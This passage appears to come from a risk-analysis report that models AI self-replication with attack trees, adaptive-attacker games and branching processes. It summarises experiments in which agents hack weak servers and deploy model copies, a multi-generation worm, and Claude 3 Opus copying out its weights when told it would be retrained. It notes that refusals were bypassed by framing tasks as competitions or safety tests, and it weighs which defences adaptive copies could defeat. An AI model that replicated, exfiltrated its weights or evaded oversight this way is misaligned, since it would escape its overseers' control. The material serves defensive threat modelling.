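Splitting leaves makes each question easier but increases this work. Murray and colleagues warn that experts may then imagine different ways of carrying out each small step, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could actually happen.

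Some of the experts' answers were hard to make sense of. One expert's estimate was a third of the starting value for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average, as people who know they disagree with their colleagues might. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. In a separate check, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can spot large errors, although only one reviewer was tested.

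Murray and colleagues also asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. In the scenario the human experts had covered, the model's step probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of other quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. A replication tree needs only the step probabilities, where the model and the humans agreed most closely. But the model's agreement with the nine human experts doesn't show that either is right, and Jackson and colleagues point out that using AI models to judge the risks of AI is circular. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

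### Ranges instead of points

An analyst can carry this uncertainty up the tree. As with costs, calculating the root once with all the lowest values and once with all the highest gives the full range. Changing one leaf at a time shows which estimate matters most:

| Leaf | Plausible range (illustration) | Chance of reaching the root |
|---|---|---|
| t: taking over machines | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.19 to 0.36 |
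| m: obtaining money | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.17 to 0.34 |
| d: deploying a copy | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.19 to 0.30 |
| w1: copying its own weights | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| All four at once | as above | 0.07 to 0.53 |

Better evidence about w1 would be almost useless here, however uncertain that leaf is, because the agent can usually fall back on published weights.

The range for all four leaves includes the case in which every estimate is wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how likely the values in between are. They turn each expert's range into a probability distribution, draw one value at random for every step, calculate the result and repeat this many times. In each run they take all the values from the same expert. If they mixed experts within a run, one person's optimism about some steps would often cancel another's pessimism about others,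 and the final range would look too narrow.

An analyst may be able to choose between defences even if the range at the root is wide. Jackson and colleagues make this point about separate risk models, which can give different estimates of the total damage but the same result for which measure would reduce it most. In the running tree, denying money does more than denying takeover whenever t × k2 is smaller than m × r × k1. With the other values fixed, this is true when t is below 0.42. The plausible range for t is 0.1 to 0.6, which includes values on both sides of 0.42, so the analyst can't yet rank the two defences and should look for better evidence about t.

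## Checking the tree against replication experiments

Several research groups tested AI agents on parts of replication in 2025 and 2026, so an analyst can now compare some of the running example's invented values with measurements. The experiments also test the diagram itself by showing whether agents needed the steps researchers expected, and whether success rates for single steps predict how often a whole attempt works.

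The most detailed results come from a study by Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research, who had agents break into servers and set up copies there.

### More than 1,000 attempts on weak servers

Each attempt began with an agent on one machine, which also held model weights and a harness. The agent had to take control of a second machine and get a model running on it. The researchers built the target applications, gave each one a single easy weakness and added no defences. They told the agent where the target was, but not what its weakness was.

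The open-weight models copied their own weights, while the closed models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The table leaves out attempts in which the agent refused the task.

| Agent | Attempts | Gained full control | Working copy | Working copy, given control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) | 16% |
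| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 12 (33%) | 35% |

All three versions of Claude gained control almost every time, so t in the running tree was already high on these targets. But d, how often they then got a copy working, rose from 6% for Opus 4 (released in May 2025) to 83% for Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). A single end-to-end figure would not show which leaf had improved.

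The success rates are uncertain because the counts are small. By the researchers' method for calculating error bars, 9 successes in 47 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 33%. Comparisons between open and closed models are also uncertain because the two groups used different harnesses. A closed model did the whole job in one session, while an open-weight model had to start a second agent to do the copying. The newest closed model tested dates from March 2026, so later ones may do better.

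The success rates exclude refusals. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of its 124 attempts at the first server, and GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82. Counting these as failures would lower their success rates to 7% and 15%. Excluding refusals is right for an attack tree, but an analyst who wants to know how often such an instruction would lead to a copy needs the lower figures. The researchers could often avoid refusals by describing the task as a competition or a safety test.

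### Multiplying the steps

The researchers tracked eight milestones, and their tables add a row for the start of the second agent. These are the counts for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B against the first server and against two later ones, which it attacked from machines that earlier copies had taken over:

| Step | First server | Second server | Third server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not refuse | 47 | 114 | 94 |
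| Found the target application | 45 | 114 | 94 |
| Obtained login details | 34 | 108 | 93 |
| Logged in | 31 | 90 | 91 |
| Gained full control | 30 | 107 | 90 |
| Started the second agent | 15 | 57 | 29 |
| Located the weights | 12 | 49 | 24 |
| Moved the weights to the target | 9 | 22 | 16 |
| Started the model | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Copy answered requests | 9 | 10 | 6 |

Dividing each count by the one above it gives the share of attempts that got from one step to the next. For the first server, multiplying these shares gives

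0.96 × 0.76 × 0.91 × 0.97 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 1 × 1 = 0.19

which matches the measured 19%. This looks like a successful test of the AND rule, but it could not have come out differently. Written as fractions, the product is 45/47 × 34/45 × 31/34 and so on, and every number except the first denominator and the last numerator cancels, leaving 9/47. The rates are conditional on the step before, so they multiply correctly by construction.

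The same thing happens at the second server, where one of the "shares" is 107/90, or 119%. A probability can't exceed 1, but the product is still 10/114, the correct 9%. So an analyst can't check a list of steps by multiplying its rates and comparing the result with the total from the same attempts.

A real test would use rates from one setting to predict the success rate in another. At the first server, 30% of the attempts that gained control ended with a working copy. At the second, 94% of attempts gained control, so the predicted success rate would be 28%, but the measured rate was 9%. Of the 107 attempts that gained control there, 10 produced a working copy, and at the third server 6 of 90 did. Gaining control became easier after the first server and deployment became harder, although the model and the type of task stayed the same. The researchers don't isolate the cause. Refusals may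 play some part, since the first group excludes most of its attempts and the second excludes none.

The largest loss at the first server came from the experiment's setup. Half of the attempts that gained control never started the second agent. The researchers had split the work because one agent would run out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Replication doesn't generally require starting another agent, and the closed models managed without it. The 30% for deployment is therefore specific to this model and harness, and a better harness might raise it with the same model.

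### Alternatives found after the fact

The 119% figure arose because agents could gain control of the second server directly, without the login that the list treated as necessary. Putting the two routes under an OR node corrects the tree but doesn't provide the leaf values. At least 17 attempts must have used the direct route, since 107 gained control and only 90 logged in. Some of the 90 may also have used it, so the direct route could account for anywhere from 17 to all 107. To find out how much blocking the login would help, a defender would have to check the record of each attempt to see which route the agent took.

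In a smaller anomaly of another kind, GPT-5.1 located the weights in 78 attempts but gained full control in only 77. The weights were on the machine where the agent started, so it could find them before attacking anything. Both steps were still necessary, but not in the fixed order the list gave them, so an ordinary AND node describes them correctly.

The agents that downloaded the public file instead of copying the weights did so unprompted, and Air and colleagues saw this most often with Claude Opus 4.6. In the running tree, these agents used w2, though the researchers had expected something closer to w1. Guarding only the copy on the first machine would have stopped most of the successful attempts, but not these.

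The weights node may eventually need a third child. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested ways for a model to reproduce without copying itself exactly, such as writing the instructions for training an offspring or teaching one from its own output. Small models can replicate and evolve in principle, but teaching an offspring remains technically and economically infeasible for a large model. An analyst could therefore add the third child now as a leaf with a probability close to 0 and revise the estimate later.

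### From one copy to a chain

Attempts succeeded 19% of the time at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, but the experiment doesn't support multiplying these rates to conclude that a chain of three copies would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. After a success, the researchers saved the state of the new machine, and they started attempts on the next server from saved machines. The 9% therefore describes copies that the researchers had kept and restarted, and it would apply to a chain only if those copies were typical of all successful ones. Each attempt also ended after one try, whereas a copy in operation could try again or attack a different machine.

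Refusals would also interrupt a real chain, because a copy that refuses to continue ends its branch, whatever the cause. At the third server, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 327 of 421 attempts. Air and colleagues attribute this to the name of the target application, which appeared in the instructions, so they added another application.

The researchers did run one chain without saved states. They gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it set up copies in the United States, Finland and India, each launched by the one before. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, and each server had a different weakness. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. This shows that such a chain is possible under those conditions, but one reported run isn't enough to estimate a success rate. If every link had an independent 33% chance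 of success, as Qwen3.6-27B had against the first server, about 4% of chains would produce three copies.

Later links can also be easier than the first. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which models had to spread across unfamiliar devices. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press account of the work, letting one generation pass its troubleshooting notes to the next raised the success rate of deployment from 45% to as much as 84%. A tree that gives d one fixed value would be wrong for these agents after the first copy.

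### Single steps and whole attempts

Before 2026, most evidence about replication came from tests of separate steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), as summarised by Air and colleagues, puts the success rate on such tests at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. In the Institute's RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task families. Using these scores as leaf probabilities requires care, because a task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

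Testing a step separately also gives the agent a clean start. In a whole attempt, the agent begins each step with whatever the earlier steps left behind, including half-finished installations and a partly full context window. Air and colleagues report that most failures after the second agent started came from overfilled context windows or from transfers that took too long. They distinguish these failures from a lack of ability, although the effect is the same for a defender.

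Zhou and Freeman found a similar gap. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) could already complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. One model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware in the test. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole sequence, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. The researchers had removed some of the security steps, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*.

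According to 量子位, GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on an isolated network in four of that test's five runs, and seven in the other. It installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters. As when Claude installed Qwen, the result shows that GLM-5.2 can deploy a model, but not that the deployed model could continue replicating by itself. Extrapolating from the historical rate of improvement, Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level on the simplified sequence by the end of 2026.

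When several steps rely on the same skill, a whole attempt is more likely to succeed than the product of the steps' success rates, but interference between steps has the opposite effect. An analyst who has only scores for individual steps can't tell which effect is larger without at least a few complete attempts.

Two experiments test deployment largely on its own. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked agents to copy themselves onto a machine they could already access. Of 32 systems, each built on a different model and tested ten times, 11 succeeded at least once. Their success rate rose from 10% with a 14-billion-parameter model to 70% with a 123-billion-parameter model. The copy had to keep working independently of the original, so Pan and colleagues mainly tested open-weight models. A copied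 agent that still called a company's server would stop if the company switched the server off.

Only models above a certain score on a general benchmark replicated in this study. This supports treating general ability as a common cause of success, even within the single leaf d, because the task involved transferring files, installing missing software and starting two services.

The other measurement of deployment comes from the laboratory worm.

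### Retries by many copies

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, researchers in Canada and the UK released an agent built on an open-weight model into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. Whenever the agent gained control of a machine, it launched a copy that looked for further targets. Over 15 runs of seven days each, the agent and its copies took full control of 23.1 machines on average and set up copies on 20.4 of them. The longest chains had seven generations. The paper reports that the agents took full control of 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 out of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the agents had correctly identified.

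Individual attempts were much less reliable than these totals suggest. Agents gained full control in 44% of attempts, and most of the failures came from coding mistakes after the agent had chosen a suitable method. A machine that withstood one copy would later face another, which started afresh. The copies also shared the login details they found, so success on one machine could make success on the next more likely. The running tree gives t a single value, for one try by one agent, and leaves out both repeated attempts and shared login details.

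Even the 44% depends on how the analyst averages. Machines that are hard to break into accumulate failed attempts, while an easy one is attacked only once, so an average over attempts gives the hard machines more weight. That average describes what a defender sees in a log. When the researchers instead gave every machine equal weight, which measures the chance of success against a randomly chosen target, the success rates for the two broad classes of weakness were 52% and 55%.

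Once the agents had control, they launched a copy of the harness, without the model, in 88% of cases. Most of the 33 machines had no GPU, the type of chip that large models run on, and copies on those machines were designed to send their requests to a model elsewhere. During the seven-day runs, the researchers supplied that model from a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test, full deployment, including the model, worked in 69% of 32 attempts. The agents also had purpose-built software for installing copies, because without it they kept making errors.

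In this design, a copy without a GPU has its own harness and instructions but relies on model weights hosted on another machine. It stops working when the last machine running the model goes down, so 20 such copies may be much less durable than 20 complete ones. If all copies depend on a few machines, those machines are a shared leaf in the tree, and a defender should look for them first.

Because agents sometimes changed their own code after a failure, the researchers used independent programs, rather than the agents' logs, to check each machine for signs of control and for a running copy. Anyone who measures leaf values should do the same, since an agent's record of success is weak evidence if the agent can alter the record or is mistaken.

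### Whether agents try

In all these experiments, researchers told the agents to replicate or to carry out steps that amount to it. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents attempt it without such an instruction. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models in that study attempted to replicate when given access to a cluster of machines and put under operational pressure. The UK AI Security Institute, however, has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as scores on the component tests rose.

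The difference probably comes from the situations. In another experiment that Air and colleagues cite, by Greenblatt, Denison and colleagues (2024), Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Because the rates vary so widely, a general probability that an agent will try to replicate is almost meaningless. An analyst can still estimate the probability for a particular deployment and apply it once, at the root of the tree.

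### Leaves with and without data

Matching the experiments to the running tree leaves half of it without direct evidence:

| Leaf | Closest measurement | What the test supplied or left out |
|---|---|---|
| w1: copies its own weights out | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B moved its weights in 9 of the 12 attempts that located them | The weights were unguarded on the agent's own machine |
| w2: uses published weights | Some agents downloaded the public file | No separate success rate |
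| m: obtains money | None in a whole attempt | No agent had to pay for anything |
| r: rents machines | None in a whole attempt | Researchers supplied the machines |
| t: takes over machines | 30 of 47 attempts by Qwen3.5-122B-A10B; 44% of attempts by the worm | Weak targets and no defences |
| d: deploys a working copy | From 9 of 30 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to 29 of 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 installing Qwen | Machines with suitable hardware |
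| k1: pays for replacements | None | No test lasted long enough |
| k2: replaces machines by takeover | None | Nobody removed a machine that a copy needed |

The values for d depend on where the leaf begins. If it begins at the moment of control, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 30% of cases and Qwen3.6-27B in 57%. If it begins when the weights arrive, the rates are 100% (9 of 9) and 59% (16 of 27), which reverses the order of the two models. An analyst who uses the 9 of 12 figure for moving the weights must start d when the weights arrive, because starting it earlier would count the same failures twice.

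The 75% figure for moving weights is also a poor estimate of w1 in the running example, where the agent has to get the weights out of a developer's systems. It may be closer for an open-weight model already installed on an ordinary server.

The study gives hardware rental prices but no probability that an agent could earn the money to pay them. Air and colleagues put the rent at $1 to $2 an hour for Qwen3.6-27B and $5 to $8 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Keeping one copy running for three months would therefore cost roughly $2,000 to $4,000 for the smaller model and $11,000 to $17,000 for the larger. m has to bring in that much, before any losses.

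Outside experts mostly questioned the value for t. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring, partly because an agent that sends 100 gigabytes across the network for every new copy is easy to notice. Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle, but reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up while companies typically take days to detect an intruder. Each argument is plausible for some networks, but neither experiment included anyone trying to detect the agent.

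The experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using such agents than about agents acting alone. A criminal could supply the money, the first machines and an open-weight model. In the running tree, that satisfies m, r and w2 from the start, so the outcome would depend more on the leaves that the experiments did measure.

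Air and colleagues think that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. None of their agents had to do this. The leaf t should therefore be an AND node over finding a suitable machine and gaining control of it, with data only for the second part. Zhou and Freeman's work suggests that machines other than servers with GPUs may also be suitable. They ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 cheap television boxes connected together, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and they had set it up by hand.

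Leaving out the chance of finding a suitable machine could reverse a conclusion. With the running example's other values, denying takeover does more than denying money when t is above 0.42. An analyst who set t to 30 out of 47, or 0.64, would therefore give priority to denying takeover. But if the agent had only a 50% chance of finding a suitable machine (an invented figure), t would fall to 0.32, and denying money would do more.

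## Agents that change route as they learn

A route is a set of steps fixed in advance. An adaptive agent instead follows a policy, a rule that gives the next step for each combination of earlier successes and failures. No single route can describe a policy such as renting machines, taking some over if renting fails, and stopping if that fails too.

In the running example, an agent that commits to its best route reaches the root with probability 0.151. With the same invented leaf values, an agent that can try every alternative once reaches it with probability 0.254. The increase doesn't depend on learning, because an agent that attempted all eight leaves regardless of the results would succeed just as often. Learning affects how much the agent spends and how soon it succeeds.

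### Paying for one step at a time

The earlier calculation of gains and losses charged the agent for its whole plan in advance. Suppose instead that it pays for each step only when it gets there. It fetches published weights, looks for money and rents machines. If it can't find money or can't rent, it tries to take machines over. It then deploys a copy and tries any ways of replacing machines that are still available. It gives up once it can no longer reach the root.

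| How the agent proceeds (illustration) | Average cost | Chance | Outcome if success is worth 150 | Worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents, and pays for everything in advance | 26 | 0.151 | −3.3 | 4.2 |
| Rents, and stops at the first failure | 15.4 | 0.151 | 7.3 | 14.9 |
| Prepares both renting and takeover in advance | 50 | 0.252 | −12.3 | 0.3 |
| Switches between them as it learns | 30.6 | 0.252 | 7.1 | 19.7 |

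If success is worth 150, an agent that had to pay in advance would do nothing, but one that pays step by step would go ahead. Its best policy is to give up if it can't find money and to switch to takeover only after later failures, which gives an outcome of 8.9. If success is worth 200, it should try takeover whether it fails to find money or fails later.

Paying step by step also weakens an earlier result about deterrence. When success is worth 200 and the agent can't obtain money, committing to takeover in advance has an outcome of −7.4, so the agent doesn't attack. Paying step by step raises the outcome to −0.1. The agent still doesn't attack, but it would if t cost 19.9 instead of 20.

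In the early attack-tree models that Kordy and colleagues describe in their 2013 survey, the attacker takes all steps at once. From 2010, serial models put the steps in a prescribed order. Buldas and Stepanenko then let the attacker choose any order and revise it after each result, but calculated only an upper bound on the attacker's gain. A negative upper bound is enough for a defender, because it means that no policy gives the attacker a gain.

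### An index for each step

*Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of switching. An attacker needs to get past either of two defences. The first attempt on the first defence succeeds with probability 0.8, and if it fails, a second attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. The second defence allows only one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.7. The attacker should start with the first defence, switch to the second if that fails, and return to the first if the second attempt also fails. The three attempts have a 0.976 chance of success in any order, but switching after the first failure gives a 0.94 chance of success within two attempts, compared with 0.92 for trying the first defence again.

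*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, September 2026) extended this work to more complicated diagrams. These combine steps in series, which the attacker must complete in order, with steps in parallel, any one of which is enough. In an attack tree, these would be ordered AND nodes and OR nodes. Each attempt at a step takes a set time. The chance of success stays the same or falls after each failure, and after a fixed number of failures the attacker can never try that step again.

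In one illustration, the attacker fails twice at step A and switches to B, which succeeds on the second attempt and opens D and E. The attacker fails once at each of these, then returns to A and fails a third time, which locks it out of A. It then completes D, completes F on the second attempt, and reaches the target. Six of its ten attempts were on B, D and F, the steps in the successful path.

Success also loses value with time. Reaching the target at time T is worth e^(−λT), where λ sets how fast the value falls, and never reaching it is worth 0. Tan and colleagues point out that the discount can also represent detection. If the defender catches the attacker at a constant rate λ and this ends the attack, e^(−λT) is the chance that the attacker is still free at time T. The model's values are therefore time-discounted scores, which equal plain probabilities of success only if λ is 0.

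The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the size of the diagram, but Tan and colleagues prove that the attacker never needs to compare them. Each available step has a number called an index, and always attempting the step with the highest index is a best policy. This extends the Gittins index, a 1979 result about dividing effort among uncertain projects.

To see what the index measures, imagine that somebody offers the attacker a payment to abandon a step and everything it leads to. The index is the smallest payment that the attacker should accept. For a step that leads straight to the target, it is

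index = βp / (1 − β(1 − p))

where p is the chance that the next attempt succeeds and β is the discount for the time that the attempt takes. If a step leads to further steps, the formula uses their value in place of the full prize.

Each step's index depends on the number of failures at that step and on what lies beyond it, but not on how the attacker has fared with the alternatives. A failure therefore changes only one index. Tan and colleagues calculate all the indices in two passes through the diagram, one up from the leaves and one back down. In their tests, this took less than 15 seconds for every network, whereas a standard method that works through every possible situation did not finish any of them in 15 minutes.

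### One prerequisite that opens twenty chances

Tan and colleagues use an example to show why listing routes separately can mislead. With λ set to 1, an attacker can choose between:

- step A, which takes 2.5 units of time and always succeeds;
- step B, which takes 1 unit, always succeeds, and opens twenty quick chances. Each chance takes 0.1 units, succeeds with probability 0.1 and allows one attempt.

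Step A is worth e^(−2.5) = 0.0821. An analyst who treats the twenty chances as separate routes gives each its own copy of B. Each route then takes 1.1 units of time for a 10% chance, so its index is 0.048. This is lower than 0.0821, so the attacker seems to do best by choosing A, however many chances there are.

The attacker needs to complete B only once to open all twenty chances, which gives B an index of 0.177. Once B is done, each chance has an index of 0.49, so the attacker tries them one after another and returns to A only if all twenty fail. This policy has a value of 0.1769, more than twice that of choosing A. B would be the better choice even with only three chances.

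Both policies always succeed eventually because A never fails, so the difference comes only from speed. The adaptive policy takes 2.2 units of time on average, not much less than 2.5. But it often succeeds much sooner, and the discount gives early successes more weight.

In the running tree, money has a similar role to B, because having it allows the agent both to rent and to pay for replacements. But the index rule doesn't apply to the tree as a whole, because the root is an unordered AND node and m and t each appear twice, whereas Tan and colleagues allow each step to appear only once. They prove that allowing unordered AND nodes makes finding the best policy weakly NP-hard. When two steps are both necessary, the attacker can start with either, and the better choice may depend on the attacker's other options in the tree, so a single number for each step is no longer enough to decide which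 to take first.

An analyst can still solve the running tree by brute force. Each of its eight leaves is untried, completed or failed, so there are at most 3⁸ = 6,561 situations to work through backwards from the end.

### Acting after a lucky break

An attack–fault tree has leaves for the attacker's actions and for accidental failures that could help the attacker. A bank robber, for instance, may hack the alarm or benefit from a power cut. For an AI agent, a helpful chance event would be somebody publishing a model good enough to make w2 worthwhile. An agent that could wait to see whether this happened might never need to attempt w1.

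Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, calculates how much such waiting is worth. In his example, a system has two components and shuts down if either is disabled. A component is disabled only if it fails by chance, with probability 0.5, and the attacker also attacks it, at a cost of 10. An attacker who must act before seeing any failures can spend 20 to attack both components, with a 0.75 chance of success. An attacker who can wait to see which components fail attacks only one that has failed. The chance of success is still 0.75, but the cost is at most 10 and averages 7.5, because the attacker spends nothing in the quarter of cases where neither component fails.

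In a Markov decision process, the attacker chooses some changes of state and others happen by chance. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg builds one from a binary decision diagram, the tool that also gives exact costs for trees with shared leaves. The analyst again works backwards from the end, averaging the two outcomes at each chance event. At each action, the analyst considers both options and discards any that cost more without raising the chance of success. The order of the leaves must match what the attacker knows at each decision.

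He also applied the method to a tree of ways that an oil pipeline could leak. Of 2³¹ possible strategies, only four were on the Pareto front for chance of success and maximum attack time. A strategy that took up to 541 units of time had a 5% chance of causing a leak, and one that took up to 546 was certain to cause one, so an attacker with a strict limit of 541 would be far less dangerous than one with slightly more time.

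A limit on the highest possible cost suits an attacker with a fixed budget and one attempt, such as an agent that has just earned its first money. Average cost is a better measure when an attacker has many similar targets, as a population of copies might.

This method works for the running tree because it can handle shared leaves and unordered AND nodes. It can also represent a step that may fail, by pairing an action with a chance event whose outcome the agent sees only after paying for the action. But the analyst must fix the order of the agent's decisions in advance. A fixed order would allow only one of the two routes to takeover in the step-by-step policy above, where the agent turns to takeover before deployment if it can't rent, and after deployment if it can't pay for replacements.

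### Assumptions that overstate the agent

Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every success rate and how the defender has divided its resources. Ling and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the success rates, though they call estimating them arguably one of the hardest tasks in modelling cybersecurity. Small errors in the rates made little difference in their tests. An AI agent's errors could be large, since even researchers have no direct measurements for half of the leaves in the running tree.

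The models can represent an agent that learns about a step by failing at it. One formula that Ling and colleagues use gives the chance of success after k failures as

p(k) = a / (a + b + k)

If a is 0.6 and b is 1.4, for example, the estimate for taking over machines starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.2 after one failure and 0.15 after two. In the models, a failure at one step doesn't change the estimates for the others. If the steps rely on a common skill, switching routes would help the agent less than it does in the models.

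Tan and colleagues also assume that the attacker always makes the best choice and that the defender sets up defences once and never reacts. Current agents are less reliable than this ideal attacker, as their coding mistakes in the laboratory worm experiment show. A defender who noticed a failed attempt could close the other routes before the agent reached them.

### Assumptions that understate the agent

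Under the index rule, the attacker makes one attempt at a time, but copies of an agent can work in parallel. In the example with twenty quick chances, if one copy starts on A while another completes B, and twenty copies then try the chances at once, the value rises from 0.18 to about 0.30. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that today's worms and networks of hijacked computers make many nearly identical attempts, so a defence that stops one usually stops them all.

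Lohn examines what would happen if AI made each attempt different. If an attempt has to get past n defences, each of which fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is about 0.1%. Each further defence like these would more than halve every attempt's chance of success, so adding seventeen would offset a millionfold increase in the number of attempts.

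Defenders lose much of this advantage if the attacker can keep its progress. Suppose there are three defences, each with a 10% chance of failing. An attacker who starts afresh every time needs 1,000 attempts on average to get past all three at once. If each defence stays broken once beaten, the attacker can expect only about 27 failures, because the difficulties of the defences add up instead of multiplying.

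The attacker in Tan and colleagues' model also keeps its progress, but practice cannot raise its chance of success at a step. AI agents may improve, as later generations did in Zhou and Freeman's experiments. A lockout may not last either, if a new copy can start with a clean record.

Lohn leaves out sharing between attackers because attackers would worry that defenders were listening. Copies of one agent may have less reason to avoid sharing, and those in the worm experiment did share login details. The diagram is also fixed in all these models, so the agent can't discover a route that the analyst missed.

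### Where to spend on defence

The example with one prerequisite and twenty chances also shows how the wrong model of the attacker can misdirect a defender's budget. Suppose a defender can add 0.5 units of delay anywhere. An analyst who treats the chances as separate routes expects the attacker to choose A, and so would put the delay there. This would hardly affect an adaptive attacker, who uses A only as a last resort:

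| Where the defender adds 0.5 units of delay | Value to an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.177 |
| Step A | 0.177 |
| Spread evenly over the twenty chances | 0.157 |
| Step B | 0.107 |

Delaying B works best because the attacker has to complete it before trying any of the chances.

Ling and colleagues measured this kind of mistake in simulations. The defender divided a fixed amount of delay among several routes, each with three defences in a row. They compared allocations designed for the best adaptive attacker with allocations designed for a greedy one, who always makes the attempt with the highest immediate discounted chance of success. Against the adaptive attacker, the allocations designed for the greedy one allowed 1.2 to 2.6 times as much value as those designed for the adaptive one.

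The defender also overestimated how well its defences would work. In one setting with eight routes, defences designed for a greedy attacker should have held the attacker's value to 0.16, but the adaptive attacker got 0.70. Defences designed for the adaptive attacker would have held it to 0.39. More routes also helped the attacker, because the defender had to spread the same budget more thinly.

An attacker can find gaps in a network's defences by trial and error alone. In *The Illusion of Optimal Defense*, Shin, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used an optimisation program to choose in advance which points of a network to defend. An attacker that learned from experience found efficient ways round these defences and consistently did better than attackers that acted at random.

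If copies share information, the defender's response to catching one matters a great deal. In one of Lohn's examples, a system has 15 defences, each taking 20 attempts on average to break, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through is less than 5%. Doubling the number of defences, the attempts needed to break each one, or the detection rate would reduce that chance to about one in 100 million.

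These figures assume that the defender repairs every broken defence after each detection, which erases every copy's progress. If the defender just shut down the copies it caught, and the rest pooled what they had learned, the whole group would need only about 285 failed attempts and lose about 14 copies.

How much delay helps the defender also depends on detection. If λ is 0, waiting does not hurt the attacker, and the slow, safe step has the same value as the twenty quick chances. Slowing an agent's efforts to obtain money would achieve little if the agent could keep trying unnoticed.

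## Growth, feedback and routes missing from the tree

An attack tree describes one attempt to reach one goal. But once a copy of an agent is running, it can start the whole attempt again, and so can each of its successors. Whether the number of copies then rises or falls depends on how often attempts succeed, how quickly defenders remove copies, and whether one success makes the next easier. A tree with fixed leaf values can't show this, and it also leaves out any step the analyst didn't think of. Other models and checks can help with both problems, which more careful arithmetic on the same tree would not solve. The probabilities and rates in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

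### Lines of copies that grow or die out

In a branching process, each member of a population leaves a random number of successors and then disappears. Watson and Galton introduced the model in 1875 to study how families die out. Suppose each copy of an agent makes five independent attempts to set up another copy before somebody shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.25. A copy then leaves 1.25 successors on average, so the expected number of copies grows by a quarter in every generation. The line may still end early, because the first copy has a 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24 chance of leaving no successors.

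Let q be the probability that the line eventually dies out. For this to happen, each of the five attempts must either fail or produce a copy whose own line dies out, so

q = (0.75 + 0.25q)⁵

The equation always has the solution q = 1, but the probability that one copy's line dies out is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that poison themselves, uses the same rule. Here q is about 0.55. If ten copies start independently, all ten lines die out with probability q¹⁰, or about 0.003.

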